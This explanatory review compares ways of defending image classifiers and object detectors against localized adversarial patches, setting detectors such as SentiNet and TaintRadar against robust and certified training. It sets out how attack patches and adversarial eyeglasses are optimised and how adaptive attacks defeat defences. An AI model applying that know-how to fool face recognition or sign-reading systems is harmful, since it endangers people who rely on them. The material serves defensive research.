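# Detecting localized adversarial examples without retraining the model: detection and robust training compared

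## What localized adversarial examples are and where a defence can act

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained model go wrong. In a localized adversarial example, an attacker has altered one small, contiguous region of an image so that a neural network misclassifies the whole image. The region may be a sticker on a table, a printed pair of glasses or a square of coloured noise pasted into a file. People can usually see it, but they may not recognize it as an attack.

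One obvious response is to retrain the network until it classifies such images correctly. Another is to leave the network unchanged and add a check that flags suspicious inputs. *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues for the check, on the grounds that robust training does not block these attacks completely and cannot protect models already in use. Whether this argument holds depends a good deal on how the attacks work and on what "retraining" means.

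### From pixels to a ranked list of labels

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for the colours. Most of the attacks in this literature target convolutional networks, whose early layers slide small filters across the grid. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarser grid whose high values mark where a pattern appears. Early filters respond to edges and textures, and later ones respond to things like a wheel or an ear. The last convolutional layer still shows roughly where each pattern lies in the image, so several defences start from that layer.

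Further layers then turn the feature maps into one raw score per label, called a logit. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits $Z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_k e^{Z_k}}$$

A toy network with three labels might assign logits of 4 to "banana", 2 to "lemon" and 1 to "toaster". The softmax turns these into probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, so the network outputs "banana". If an attacker adds something to the picture that raises the toaster logit from 1 to 7, the network outputs "toaster" with a probability of 95%. The probability of "banana" drops to about 5%, even though its logit hasn't changed. Real networks work the same way with more labels. For example, VGG16, a standard test network, ranks the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs.

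### Faint changes and visible ones

Most early work on adversarial examples spread the damage thinly. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that makes the network's error $L$ as large as possible while every pixel moves only a little:

$$\max_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ the correct label and $\epsilon$ a small limit. The resulting image looks like the original to a human. The attack requires control over every pixel, which somebody standing in front of a camera does not have.

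*Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 study by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, tested attacks on face recognition. When an attack could alter the whole face in a digital file, it succeeded every time, with a mean change of 1.7 per pixel. But printing such a pattern and scanning it back in introduced a mean error of 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times the size of the attack, so a pattern that faint would be lost in printing.

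In a localized attack, the attacker can change pixels only inside one region of the image, but can set them to any value instead of being limited to small changes. The region can therefore contain strong colours and large shapes, which survive low-quality printing and changes in lighting or viewing position. This lets the attacker print the region and place it in a real scene as an object.

### The toaster patch and the glasses

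The best-known such object is the sticker from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). VGG16 classified a photo of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, the model classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

To make the patch $p$, they pasted it into many training images $x$ at random locations $l$, with random rotations and sizes $t$, and adjusted its pixels to raise the average log-probability of the target label $\hat{y}$:

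$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

$A$ stands for the pasting. Because the average runs over many scenes, the patch cannot depend on any one background. As a control, the group pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which worked far worse. The group argues that a classifier must choose a single label for a picture with several things in it, so it learns to go by the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. The printed patch also worked against a commercial phone app that the group had not trained on, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

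The glasses came a year earlier and were tailored to one wearer. Sharif and his co-authors printed patterned eyeglass frames on glossy paper, at about $0.22 a pair, and stuck them onto real frames. The printed frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. To find the pattern, the researchers took a set of photographs of the wearer and searched for colours that would fool the network on all of them. The search penalized abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which cameras blur, and colours that the printer could not reproduce. The researchers also shifted and tilted the frames slightly during the search, because glasses slip.

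Three of the researchers wore the adversarial eyeglass frames. In dodging, where the wearer only wants to avoid being recognized, they succeeded in 80% to 100% of images. The 80% result came from a man whose smaller frames never worked against one of the networks. He needed a larger pair covering 10% of the image, perhaps because he was the only glasses-wearer among the people that network had learned to recognize. Impersonating a chosen person was harder. One researcher passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of images, while another passed as Clive Owen in only 16.13%. All the tests took place indoors, at a fixed distance and with a neutral expression. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) later reported frames that were more robust and less conspicuous.

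The toaster patch is a universal attack, since one object causes errors on arbitrary images. The glasses are a partial attack because they work only for one wearer, or more generally for one or a few source labels. The mathematics is nearly the same for both, and they differ mostly in which images go into the average. Li and colleagues varied this by making patches from 1, 4 or 16 images, and treated the single-image patches as partial. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark set of ready-made patches, describes an earlier attack that falls between the two, whose patch changes the model's predictions for a few chosen classes but not for the others.

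The distinction matters to a defender because a partial attack is harder to notice. A sticker that makes a model classify everything as a toaster will soon draw attention, whereas glasses that fool the model only when their owner wears them look like ordinary glasses.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model lists what the attacker may do, and a claim that a defence works means little without one. In the fairly typical threat model of *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), the attacker may change the pixels of a region without limit and may put the region anywhere. The defender does not know the region's size, only that it is much smaller than the image. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, used a simpler version with a single rectangle of fixed dimensions. Real objects can have other shapes, and there can be more than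 one. Li and colleagues also tried stars, lightning bolts and two copies of a patch in opposite corners.

Stickers on a stop sign are a common example in this field, but they stop being a localized attack when the image is shrunk too far. Many traffic-sign networks shrink their input to 32 by 32 pixels, which turns the stickers into a few scattered dots. Li and colleagues concede that their method cannot find those dots. The threat model also excludes tampering with the training data. The network is already trained, and the attacker can only change what the camera records.

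The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much as the size of the region. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can use them to compute which pixel changes help. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and may send the network inputs and observe its outputs, or build a patch using other networks and hope it also works on the target.

To test whether patches carry over between networks, Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, took patches tuned to three older networks and applied them to ten. Accuracy fell from 76% to 30% on ResNet-18, one of the three, and from 83% to 61% on ResNet-50, which was not among them. A vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of tiles, fell only from 85% to 83%. Transformers can still be vulnerable to white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to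 the model. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, report that such attacks reduced a vision transformer's accuracy from 83.85% to 0%. The two groups used different patches, so the comparison is rough, but most of the difference between their transformer results probably comes from what the attacker knew about the model.

The attacker may also know the defence. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack, and many defences that looked strong have failed against one.

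Most experiments paste the adversarial region into image files instead of printing it. Wu and colleagues point out that this makes the simulated attacker somewhat stronger than a real one, who has to cope with viewing angles and ink.

### Where a defence can act

A defender can change the network's weights, modify the input before it reaches the network, or run a detector alongside the network. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) divides defences without formal proofs in much the same way, into robust training, input purification and detection.

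Robust training changes the network's weights. In its usual form, adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and trains the network to label them correctly. The result is an ordinary classifier that should be harder to fool.

Purification repairs the image before the classifier labels it, without changing the classifier's weights. PatchBlock, for example, cuts each image into overlapping windows, looks for those whose statistics stand out from the rest, and compresses them to remove fine adversarial detail. Masking also acts on the input, but it covers parts of the image instead of repairing them.

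A detector runs alongside the network and checks whether its prediction can be trusted. TaintRadar, the system of Li and colleagues, removes the region that most supports the predicted label and checks how far that label falls in the ranking. A detector alone raises an alarm but doesn't provide a corrected label. Wu and colleagues consider this a basic weakness, since even perfect detection doesn't determine what to do with the flagged image. This is less of a problem for a door, which can stay shut until a guard comes, than for a moving car, which still has to act.

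Published classifications of defences disagree. *IPG* (2025) groups detection with removal and puts certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, in a separate class. But having a proof does not determine where a defence acts. Some certified methods build the guarantee in during training, while others, such as *PatchCleanser* (2021), mask the input to an existing classifier. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists a detector called ADNet under "model modification" but describes it as an independent module. Classifying defences by where they act is more useful to someone with a finished model, because where a defence acts determines whether that person can use it at all.

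### Three meanings of "without retraining"

In the strictest sense, "without retraining" means that the defence involves no training at all. PatchBlock qualifies because it works out what counts as unusual afresh for each image. TaintRadar also qualifies, but such defences nearly always need some tuning, and TaintRadar uses 200 clean images to set two thresholds.

"Without retraining" can also mean, more loosely, that the defender leaves the guarded model unchanged but trains a separate helper model. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) lists several such helpers: SAC trains a network to outline patches, NAPGuard trains one to draw boxes around them, and Jedi uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, to complete a rough outline. Kumar and Agarwal train simpler classifiers on features taken from existing networks. None of these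 methods has side effects on the guarded model, but the defender may need a collection of patches to train on, and the helper may miss patches unlike those in the collection. Kumar and Agarwal found that features from VGG16 worked best for patches the detector had trained on, while features from a vision transformer worked best for new ones.

In its loosest sense, "without retraining" means "without retraining from scratch", so the defender can fine-tune the guarded model. This can take little training. Sharif and colleagues built their test networks by keeping 37 layers of an existing face recognizer and training one new layer on about 40 photographs per person. But fine-tuning still changes the weights, so the owner has to test the model again. Fine-tuning against attacks therefore counts as robust training.

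Owners have several reasons to want one of the stricter kinds. They may lack data, as Sharif and colleagues did when they could not collect enough photographs to train more layers. They may lack money, and Li and colleagues cite the high cost of robust training and its poor results at the scale of ImageNet. Chattopadhyay and colleagues add that adversarial training is too demanding for small devices in cars and cameras. This is only partly convincing, because the extra computation happens before deployment and a hardened network of the same design runs no slower. A company that bought its model may have no access to the weights. Where a regulator or a customer has approved a particular model, changing its weights may require a new approval.

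Some defences that avoid retraining still require access to the model's internals. TaintRadar needs gradients from inside the network, so a company that rents a classifier and receives only labels could not run it. The company could still run PatchBlock, which needs only the image.

### Measuring success

Detectors and retrained networks are scored differently. Suppose a door camera takes 1,000 photographs, and in 50 of them the visitor wears adversarial glasses that fool the network. A detector flags 45 of those 50, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 90%. It also flags 57 of the other 950, a false positive rate (FPR) of 6%. The guard gets 102 alarms, and more than half are false. The false share would be larger if attacks were rarer, as they presumably are at most doors.

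If a retrained network replaces the detector, the attacker can make new glasses to fool it. If the network still identifies 35 of the 50 visitors correctly, its robust accuracy is 70%. It gets 15 attacked photographs wrong, while the detector missed 5, but it correctly names 35 people whom the detector could at best have stopped.

TPR and robust accuracy are computed over different sets of images. Li and colleagues made 1,000 attempts with digital glasses and computed TPR over the 978 that fooled the network. Robust accuracy normally covers every attacked image, including those on which the attack failed, and images the network would misclassify even without an attack also lower it. Placing PatchBlock in front of the vision transformer raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 77.9%, and the fair comparison for that figure is the model's clean accuracy of 83.85% rather than 100%.

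## The case for training the model to be robust

Supporters of robust training argue that a classifier should give the correct answer even under attack. A car approaching a stop sign covered in stickers needs to read "stop", and a detector can only raise an alarm, which is why Wu and colleagues regard detection as the weaker goal. According to *IPG*, robust training also avoids the computation that detectors and certified defences add to every image, which matters for speed in real-time systems.

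Supporters also point to the many rival defences that have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) broke two defences that clean up the image before the network sees it. Local Gradient Smoothing dampens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and Digital Watermarking masks areas with an unusually strong influence on the network's error. Against an ordinary patch of 42 by 42 pixels, ImageNet classifiers were 78% accurate with Local Gradient Smoothing and 56% accurate with Digital Watermarking. Under adaptive attack, their accuracies fell to 14% and 13% respectively.

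Adversarial training has mostly avoided this problem. It adds no separate component for an attacker to work around, so a standard white-box attack on the retrained network already targets the defence.

### The min-max objective

Adversarial training solves a minimization with a maximization inside it:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y)\right]$$

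Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $D$ for the training images $x$ with their correct labels $y$, and $\Delta$ for the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. In the inner half, the attacker searches for the most harmful allowed change given the current weights. In the outer half, the developer adjusts the weights until even those worst changes cause little error on average. Ordinary training has only the outer half, with $\delta$ fixed at zero.

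Nobody can solve the inner half exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{Proj}_{\Delta}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sgn}(\nabla_{\delta} L)\big)$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the error. PGD moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the error, and the projection pulls back any pixel that has moved further than $\Delta$ allows. After about 7 to 50 of these steps, the developer uses the result as a training example and updates the weights once. The attack then has to start again on the next batch of images, because the weights have changed and the old worst case may no longer be the worst.

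The developer has to choose $\Delta$ in advance, and the formula provides no guarantee about changes outside it. This limitation mattered a great deal for adversarial patches and glasses.

### Practising against the wrong attack

Most work on adversarial training has taken $\Delta$ to be the faint whole-image changes described earlier. Wu and his co-authors tested whether a network trained this way would also resist physical objects. They adapted an existing face recognizer to identify ten people, and it was correct on 98.94% of 470 test photographs. They then pasted adversarial glasses into the photographs, using the same frames as Sharif's group, and optimized the pattern for up to 300 steps against each defended network.

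The most robust network was trained on changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. Its accuracy was under 40% against strong glasses attacks and below 70% on clean photographs, where it had fallen because of the training. A gentler schedule, which starts with very faint changes and repeatedly doubles the limit, preserved more of the clean accuracy but gave much less protection. The group also tried randomized smoothing, in which the network labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, but accuracy was below 20% even against fairly weak glasses attacks.

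Wu's group found evidence that this happened because the networks had been trained against the wrong attack, not because robust training is too hard. They took a network trained with the gradual schedule up to a limit of 16 levels and attacked it with faint whole-image changes of up to 8 levels, the kind of attack its training had covered. It still recognized 73.62% of the faces, while the ordinary network recognized none.

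### Training against a worst-case rectangle

The group therefore replaced $\Delta$ with a single rectangle of fixed size, more like a sticker, which the attacker may put anywhere in the image and fill with any pattern. They hoped that training on rectangles would also make the model robust to glasses and other shapes that cover part of the image.

Ideally, the search would optimize a full pattern at every possible position and keep the most harmful one. This is far too slow to repeat for every training image, so the group separated the choice of position from the choice of pattern:

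1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the image, moving 5 pixels at a time for faces and 2 for the much smaller traffic signs. Run the network at each position and keep the position with the largest error.
2. Fix the rectangle there and run PGD on the pixels inside it, for up to 50 steps. In the face experiments each pixel could move by 127.5 levels in either direction, which from a mid-grey start allows any colour.
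3. Train the network to label the resulting image correctly.

The retraining took five passes through the data. The exhaustive search in step 1 runs the network separately for every position, so the researchers also tried a faster version. It computes the gradient of the error once, adds up its squared values inside each candidate rectangle, and tests the grey rectangle only at the highest-scoring positions (30 for faces, 10 for signs).

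Both searches assume that a pattern does the most harm in the same place as a blank rectangle. This seems a reasonable guess, though it need not be true. In the faces the group shows, the rectangles landed on the eyes or the upper lip, where they would also hinder a human observer.

After 1,000 attack steps, the ordinary network recognized 25% of stop signs with adversarial stickers. Gradual whole-image training raised this to 42.5% and randomized smoothing to 62.5%. Rectangle training reached 90.5% with the exhaustive search and 84% with the faster one. Both versions still recognized every clean stop sign. However, clean accuracy on the full set of 16 sign types fell from 98.69% to 92.51% with the exhaustive search and to 95.82% with the faster one.

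Rectangle training also did far better than either older method against the glasses. For universal patches on faces, the group measured how accuracy changed with the share of the image that the patch covered:

| Training of the face recognizer | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30% | 80.69% | 41.21% | 19.41% | 9.76% | 5.75% |
| Whole-image changes, gradual | 94.15% | 48.26% | 34.38% | 28.85% | 23.54% | 19.02% |
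| Worst-case rectangle (100 by 50 pixels) | 99.30% | 98.72% | 97.83% | 97.18% | 81.24% | 24.19% |

Whole-image training was worse than no defence against small patches. Training with rectangles that covered about 10% of the image gave protection well beyond that size, but the protection collapsed at 25%.

These results are strong, but the test was small. It used ten faces and 40 stop signs, so each sign accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the stop-sign result. Telling ten people apart is much easier than finding one person among thousands. The attacks were made only in image files, although this probably favours the attacker, as noted above.

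The headline figure of 90.5% accuracy after the strongest sticker attack is the best result from 16 combinations of rectangle shape, search method and number of PGD steps. The lowest was 71%, and more PGD steps didn't reliably help. Someone who applies the method to a new problem should probably expect a result within this range. Even 71% is better than the older methods' results, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of settings.

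Rectangle training gives little protection against faint changes to the whole image. Under changes of up to 4 levels, the ordinary face recognizer kept 1.70% accuracy, and the four rectangle-trained versions kept between 0.43% and 3.40%. Wu and colleagues consider such attacks outside their threat model, which is reasonable for a camera at a door but less so for a service that accepts uploaded files.

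### Training for a proof

An adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack is the share of images it classifies correctly against the attacks that were tried, so a better attack can lower it. Chiang et al. mention an improved search that found 47% more adversarial examples than a gradient-based one. They instead train the network so that some of its answers come with a proof of robustness.

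The proof uses interval bound propagation. Suppose that the patch is at a known position. Every pixel inside it could then have any value from 0 to 1, while every pixel outside has exactly one value. The method carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. For a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, the new upper and lower bounds are

$$W\,\frac{\overline{z}+\underline{z}}{2} + b \;\pm\; |W|\,\frac{\overline{z}-\underline{z}}{2}$$

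where $\overline{z}$ and $\underline{z}$ are the old ones. For example, if a unit computes $2a - 3b$ and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its centre is $-0.5$ and its half-width is 2.5, so its output lies between $-3$ and 2. At the last layer, the verifier compares the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the correct label still wins, then no pattern at that position can change the answer. The verifier repeats this for all positions, of which there are 784 for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels on an image of 32 by 32.

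The ranges are pessimistic because they are computed as if all of a layer's inputs could take their worst values at once, which is often impossible. The network therefore has to learn to keep the ranges narrow. During training, the developer feeds the worst-case score differences into the error function in place of the normal logits. This replaces the inner maximum in the min-max formula with a value guaranteed to be at least as large.

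Chiang and colleagues tried this on two standard collections of tiny images. They certified 91.6% of the test images of handwritten digits against patches of 2 by 2 pixels. CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, was much harder. With patches of 5 by 5 pixels, about 2.4% of the image, their best network had a certified accuracy of 30.3% and a clean accuracy of 47.8%. A network of that design normally reaches a clean accuracy of about 89%. Losing about 40 points of clean accuracy to get a guarantee on less than a third of the images is a poor choice for almost any product.

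Robust training also takes a lot of computation. Considering every position during training took 45.8 GPU-hours for a small network on CIFAR-10. Sampling ten random positions per image reduced this to 0.8 GPU-hours, while using a helper network to predict the most dangerous positions took 3.7 GPU-hours and gave slightly better results. These shortcuts don't weaken the proof, because the final check still covers every position. They also made it possible to train the larger network behind the 30.3% result, since training it with all positions would have taken almost 15 days.

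The group concluded that the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet in its current form. The number of patch positions alone makes this plausible, since a patch of the same relative size can go in about 36,000 places on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. *PatchCleanser*, which proves robustness by masking the input instead, likewise describes the training as computationally demanding and unsuited to large models or high-resolution images.

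### From classifiers to object detectors

Many cameras run an object detector rather than a classifier. An object detector draws a labelled box around each thing in a scene; it does not detect attacks. An attacker usually wants the detector to miss them. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted adversarial training to object detectors. They tested it against printed patches and adversarial clothing, whose patterns cover most of the body and so go beyond a localized attack.

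Wu's method searches for one bad position in an image with one main object. In a street scene, it would have to repeat the search for every person and car, so the computation would grow with their number. PBCAT avoids this search by placing a square patch at random within an object's box. It divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and uses a single gradient computation to find the half where changes would do the most harm. Within the patch, it alters only those squares, by up to 64 brightness levels. It also adds a faint change of up to 4 levels across the whole image. Only about half of the objects receive a patch, so that the network can still recognize clean objects.

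The results below show how well Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, finds people. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed people and false boxes. Each defence was tested against attacks designed to defeat it.

| Defence | Clean photographs | Printed patch | Textured clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
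| Best result of any defence without adversarial training | 96.8 | 64.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Best earlier whole-image training | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The second row favours the alternatives by combining the best scores of ten different defences, but all ten still practically failed against clothing. PBCAT lost less than one point on clean photographs, and it scored higher than the undefended network on a separate set of clean computer-generated scenes (92.5 against 86.4).

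Whole-image training did quite well here, although Wu's group had found it nearly useless against glasses. When Li, Zhu and colleagues trained with square patches alone, the score against printed patches was 35.4, slightly below the undefended network's. Adding the faint whole-image change raised it to 72.8. They cite *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, a 2024 paper by Wang, Li and colleagues, as earlier evidence that training with faint noise also helps against other kinds of attack.

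The two groups worked on different tasks, and PBCAT started from a network already adversarially trained on whole ImageNet images, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Still, the conclusion that training on faint changes does not help against physical attacks now looks too strong.

The gains were more uneven on other architectures. After the same training, DN-DETR, a transformer-based object detector, rose from 2.4 to 56.3 against printed patches but reached only 16.8 against textured clothing. The group also ran a physical test using four videos of people in adversarial clothes. The retrained Faster R-CNN found the wearers in most frames, while the ordinary one often missed them.

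### Stockpiling patches

PBCAT computes a fresh attack at every training step. Incremental Patch Generation, the method in *IPG*, builds patches beforehand and pastes them into the training images. This is simpler, but a conventional patch for YOLOv5, a fast object detector, took 49.4 hours to make. Conventional patches also tend to resemble each other, because each is optimized over the full set of images and ends up exploiting similar weaknesses.

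The new method draws a random sample of around 550 images and optimizes the patch on them for 200 rounds. It saves the result, draws another sample and continues from the same patch. This produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or about 4.5 hours each. Their success rate was 60.0%, compared with 66.9% for the conventional patch. The researchers mapped how the patches affected the network's internal features and found that the new ones were more spread out, which they took as a sign that the collection covered more of the network's weaknesses.

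They then retrained YOLOv5 on an even mix of clean and patched images. Average precision on clean images fell only from 65.8 to 65.5. The attack success rate of the patches used in training fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. But when the researchers made new patches to attack the retrained network, those succeeded 58.8% of the time.

*IPG* presents this as a significant improvement in the model's inherent robustness. That is hard to accept, because after a drop of about three points, an attacker who makes a new patch still succeeds almost as often. Plain random noise had hidden 52.5% of objects from the original network simply by covering them, and that rate fell to 17.8%. So the network had learned little beyond coping with obstructions and with 50 familiar patterns.

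The min-max formula suggests why. Building a stockpile of adversarial examples solves the inner maximization only once, against weights that then change during training. Wu's group and the PBCAT researchers kept solving it throughout training, and their networks withstood attacks made after training ended. A larger or more varied stockpile might do better, but the speed of generating examples isn't obviously the limiting factor.

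### Cost and scale

Li and colleagues based the objection about computation and ImageNet in their 2021 TaintRadar paper on two earlier papers. In the first, Chiang's group expressed doubts about using certified training on ImageNet, not adversarial training in general. In the second, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet. Their network became robust only to attacks that take a single gradient step, so the paper partly supports the objection, but it hardly shows that adversarial training was infeasible at that scale.

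Multi-step training followed two years later. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first use of PGD training on ImageNet, distributed over 53 machines. It also gives a rule of thumb that training time is the time for ordinary training multiplied by the number of attack steps, since each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. By this rule, Wu's rectangle training with 50 PGD steps made each pass through the data take roughly 50 times as long, not counting the search for a position. That would have been manageable with about 3,200 training photographs and five passes, but a million photographs would require a great deal of computation.

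Researchers have since found ways to do adversarial training without multiplying the computation. PBCAT uses a technique called free adversarial training. A single backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and the attack, so the method updates both at once. It repeats this eight times on each batch but makes one eighth as many passes through the data, so the total computation is about the same as in ordinary training.

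That is a count of operations, though, and the only comparison of measured training times is with another robust method. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the best earlier whole-image training. The researchers attribute much of the difference to a step they hadn't yet moved from the processor to the graphics card.

Adversarial training on ImageNet also still takes substantial computation, which *Generalist++* (2025) gives as the reason it remains uncommon at large scale. To save computation, the paper's experiments used 3 attack steps instead of the usual 10. The resulting ResNet-50 reached a clean accuracy of 65.48%, compared with 64.02% for standard adversarial training, and was slightly more robust to changes of up to 4 levels. Adversarial training therefore works at this scale, at least for faint changes, and the 2021 objection is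 out of date on that point.

The evidence for patches is more limited. Wu's classifiers distinguished ten faces or 16 traffic signs, and Chiang's distinguished ten classes of tiny images. PBCAT is the best evidence that patch training can handle realistic data, since it used 118,287 full-size photographs with 80 kinds of object. But the 44 hours exclude the whole-image training on ImageNet that its starting network had already received. Li, Zhu and colleagues consider such a starting network necessary for robust object detectors, and they could download one because another group had published it. They left out the YOLO family, whose designs are less standard, because no equivalent network existed and training one from scratch was more than they could take on. An owner whose camera runs YOLO would have to do that training first.

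## The case for a detector around an existing model

Many owners didn't train their model themselves, but downloaded it, bought it from a supplier or adapted somebody else's network. In *SentiNet*, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) argue that such owners need a defence they can add to a finished network. They also argue that attacks look too different from one another for a defender to rely on a list of known ones. A better detector would look for the effect that a successful patch must have on the network, whatever the patch looks like.

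Chou and colleagues built SentiNet, and Li and colleagues followed with TaintRadar. Both groups wanted a check that works on a model already in use, requires no examples of attacks and raises an alarm when it detects one. The alarm has some value of its own, because if a hardened network reads a doctored stop sign correctly, nobody finds out that someone is tampering with signs. Chou and colleagues suggest that a detector could report even failed attacks, which might discourage attackers from probing the system.

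An owner also can't be sure that a downloaded model is clean. Someone may have trained a hidden trigger into it, such as a yellow flower that makes the network classify a stop sign as a warning sign. SentiNet can detect these triggers too, because they have much the same effect as a patch.

### Testing the region on other images

SentiNet cuts out the part of the image that most supports the prediction and checks whether it has the same effect on other images:

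1. Find the region with Grad-CAM, a standard method for showing which parts of an image a convolutional network relied on. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in a late layer by how strongly it raises the predicted label's logit, then adds the maps up. SentiNet keeps every point of this heatmap that reaches 15% of the maximum.
2. Trim the region. Split the image into segments, classify each one separately and take the two most confident labels other than the prediction. Make heatmaps for those labels and subtract them, so that less of the ordinary scene remains in the region.
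3. Paste the region onto 100 clean images and count how many of them now receive the suspicious image's label.
4. Replace the region's content with random noise, paste that onto the same images and record the network's average confidence.
5. Raise an alarm if the count is unusually high for that level of confidence.

The noise test prevents false alarms on large regions. A photograph of a real toaster may produce a region that covers half the picture. Pasted onto a photograph of a dog, this region hides the dog, and the network outputs "toaster". But noise of the same size would also hide the dog, and the network's confidence would drop. Noise in place of a small patch lowers the confidence only slightly, while the patch itself changes most of the predictions. To decide what counts as unusual, SentiNet plots the number of changed predictions and the confidence under noise for a set of clean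 images, then fits a curve along their upper edge, so it needs no attacked images for this step.

SentiNet worked well on the attacks it was designed for. When Chou and colleagues pasted the toaster patch over about a quarter of each image, the patch fooled VGG16 on 338 of 400 images. SentiNet caught 333 of those, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. It did worse on the road-sign network with the flower trigger, where it caught 85% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean signs. The researchers blame that network's coarser heatmaps, which often included parts of the sign unrelated to the trigger.

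SentiNet catches stronger universal patches more easily because they fool the model on more of the clean images. It is therefore more likely to miss a patch that works on only a few images. Suppose a man wears glasses that make a face recognizer identify him as the actor A.J. Buckley. SentiNet cuts out the glasses and pastes them onto 100 other faces. The attacker tuned the pattern to one face, so it fools the recognizer on almost none of the others. An ordinary pair of glasses would give the same result, so SentiNet raises no alarm.

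Chou and colleagues acknowledged that patches made for specific images might be a problem for SentiNet. Li and colleagues later measured this problem on 978 images in which digital glasses fooled a face recognizer. Their reproduction of SentiNet flagged seven of the images (0.72%).

### Covering the region in the same image

TaintRadar avoids this problem because it covers the region in place instead of moving it to another image. It then checks how far the originally predicted label falls in the network's ranking.

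The idea came from an experiment in which Li and colleagues ranked the pixels of each image by how much they supported the predicted label, then removed them 100 at a time, starting with the most important. Averaged over 200 images, the predicted label's score fell faster in attacked images than in clean ones. This makes sense because a patch supports its label almost alone, against everything else in the picture. Once part of the patch is gone, the real object can determine the prediction. A clean photograph of a cat that loses the same number of pixels still shows enough of the cat to support the label.

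Covering the whole supporting region and raising an alarm if the label's rank falls far enough produces too many false alarms. In a clean photograph the region often contains most of the main object, and a network is unlikely to rank "cat" first once the cat is covered. TaintRadar therefore adds a stage that shrinks the covered region in clean images while leaving it fairly large in attacked ones.

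It begins with a heatmap similar to SentiNet's. TaintRadar first divides the logits by a temperature $T = 2$ before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}$$

In the earlier toy example, this softening lowers the probability of "toaster" in the attacked image from 95% to 77%. TaintRadar needs it because it uses the gradient of $\log p_c$, where $c$ is the predicted label, and this gradient vanishes as $p_c$ approaches 1. Without it, the heatmap could be almost blank when an attack drives $p_c$ very close to 1.

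Write $g_k^s$ for the average effect of feature map $A^k$ on the logit of label $s$, that is, the gradient $\partial Z_s / \partial A^k$ averaged over all positions in the map. The weight of the feature map is then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\Big[(1-p_c)\,g_k^c \;-\; \sum_{s \neq c} p_s\, g_k^s\Big]$$

The first term is large for feature maps that raise the predicted label, and the second is large for those that lower the other labels. Ordinary Grad-CAM has only the first kind of term. Li and colleagues added the second because a patch usually leaves the real object visible, so the patch has to suppress the object's label as well as raise its own. The heatmap is the weighted sum $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k$ with negative values set to zero. TaintRadar keeps the points above 15% of the heatmap's maximum.

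Next, it covers this region with a filling pattern and runs the network again. The pattern is random noise for ordinary scenes and an average face for face recognition. Some logits rise when the region disappears, which means that the region had been holding those labels down. TaintRadar takes the $K$ labels whose logits rise most and makes a new map for each one:

$$N^l = \text{ReLU}\Big(-\sum_k g_k^l A^k\Big)$$

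ReLU sets negative values to zero, and because of the minus sign, the map shows the parts of the image that count against label $l$. TaintRadar applies the 0.15 threshold again and keeps only the points that appear in all $K$ masks.

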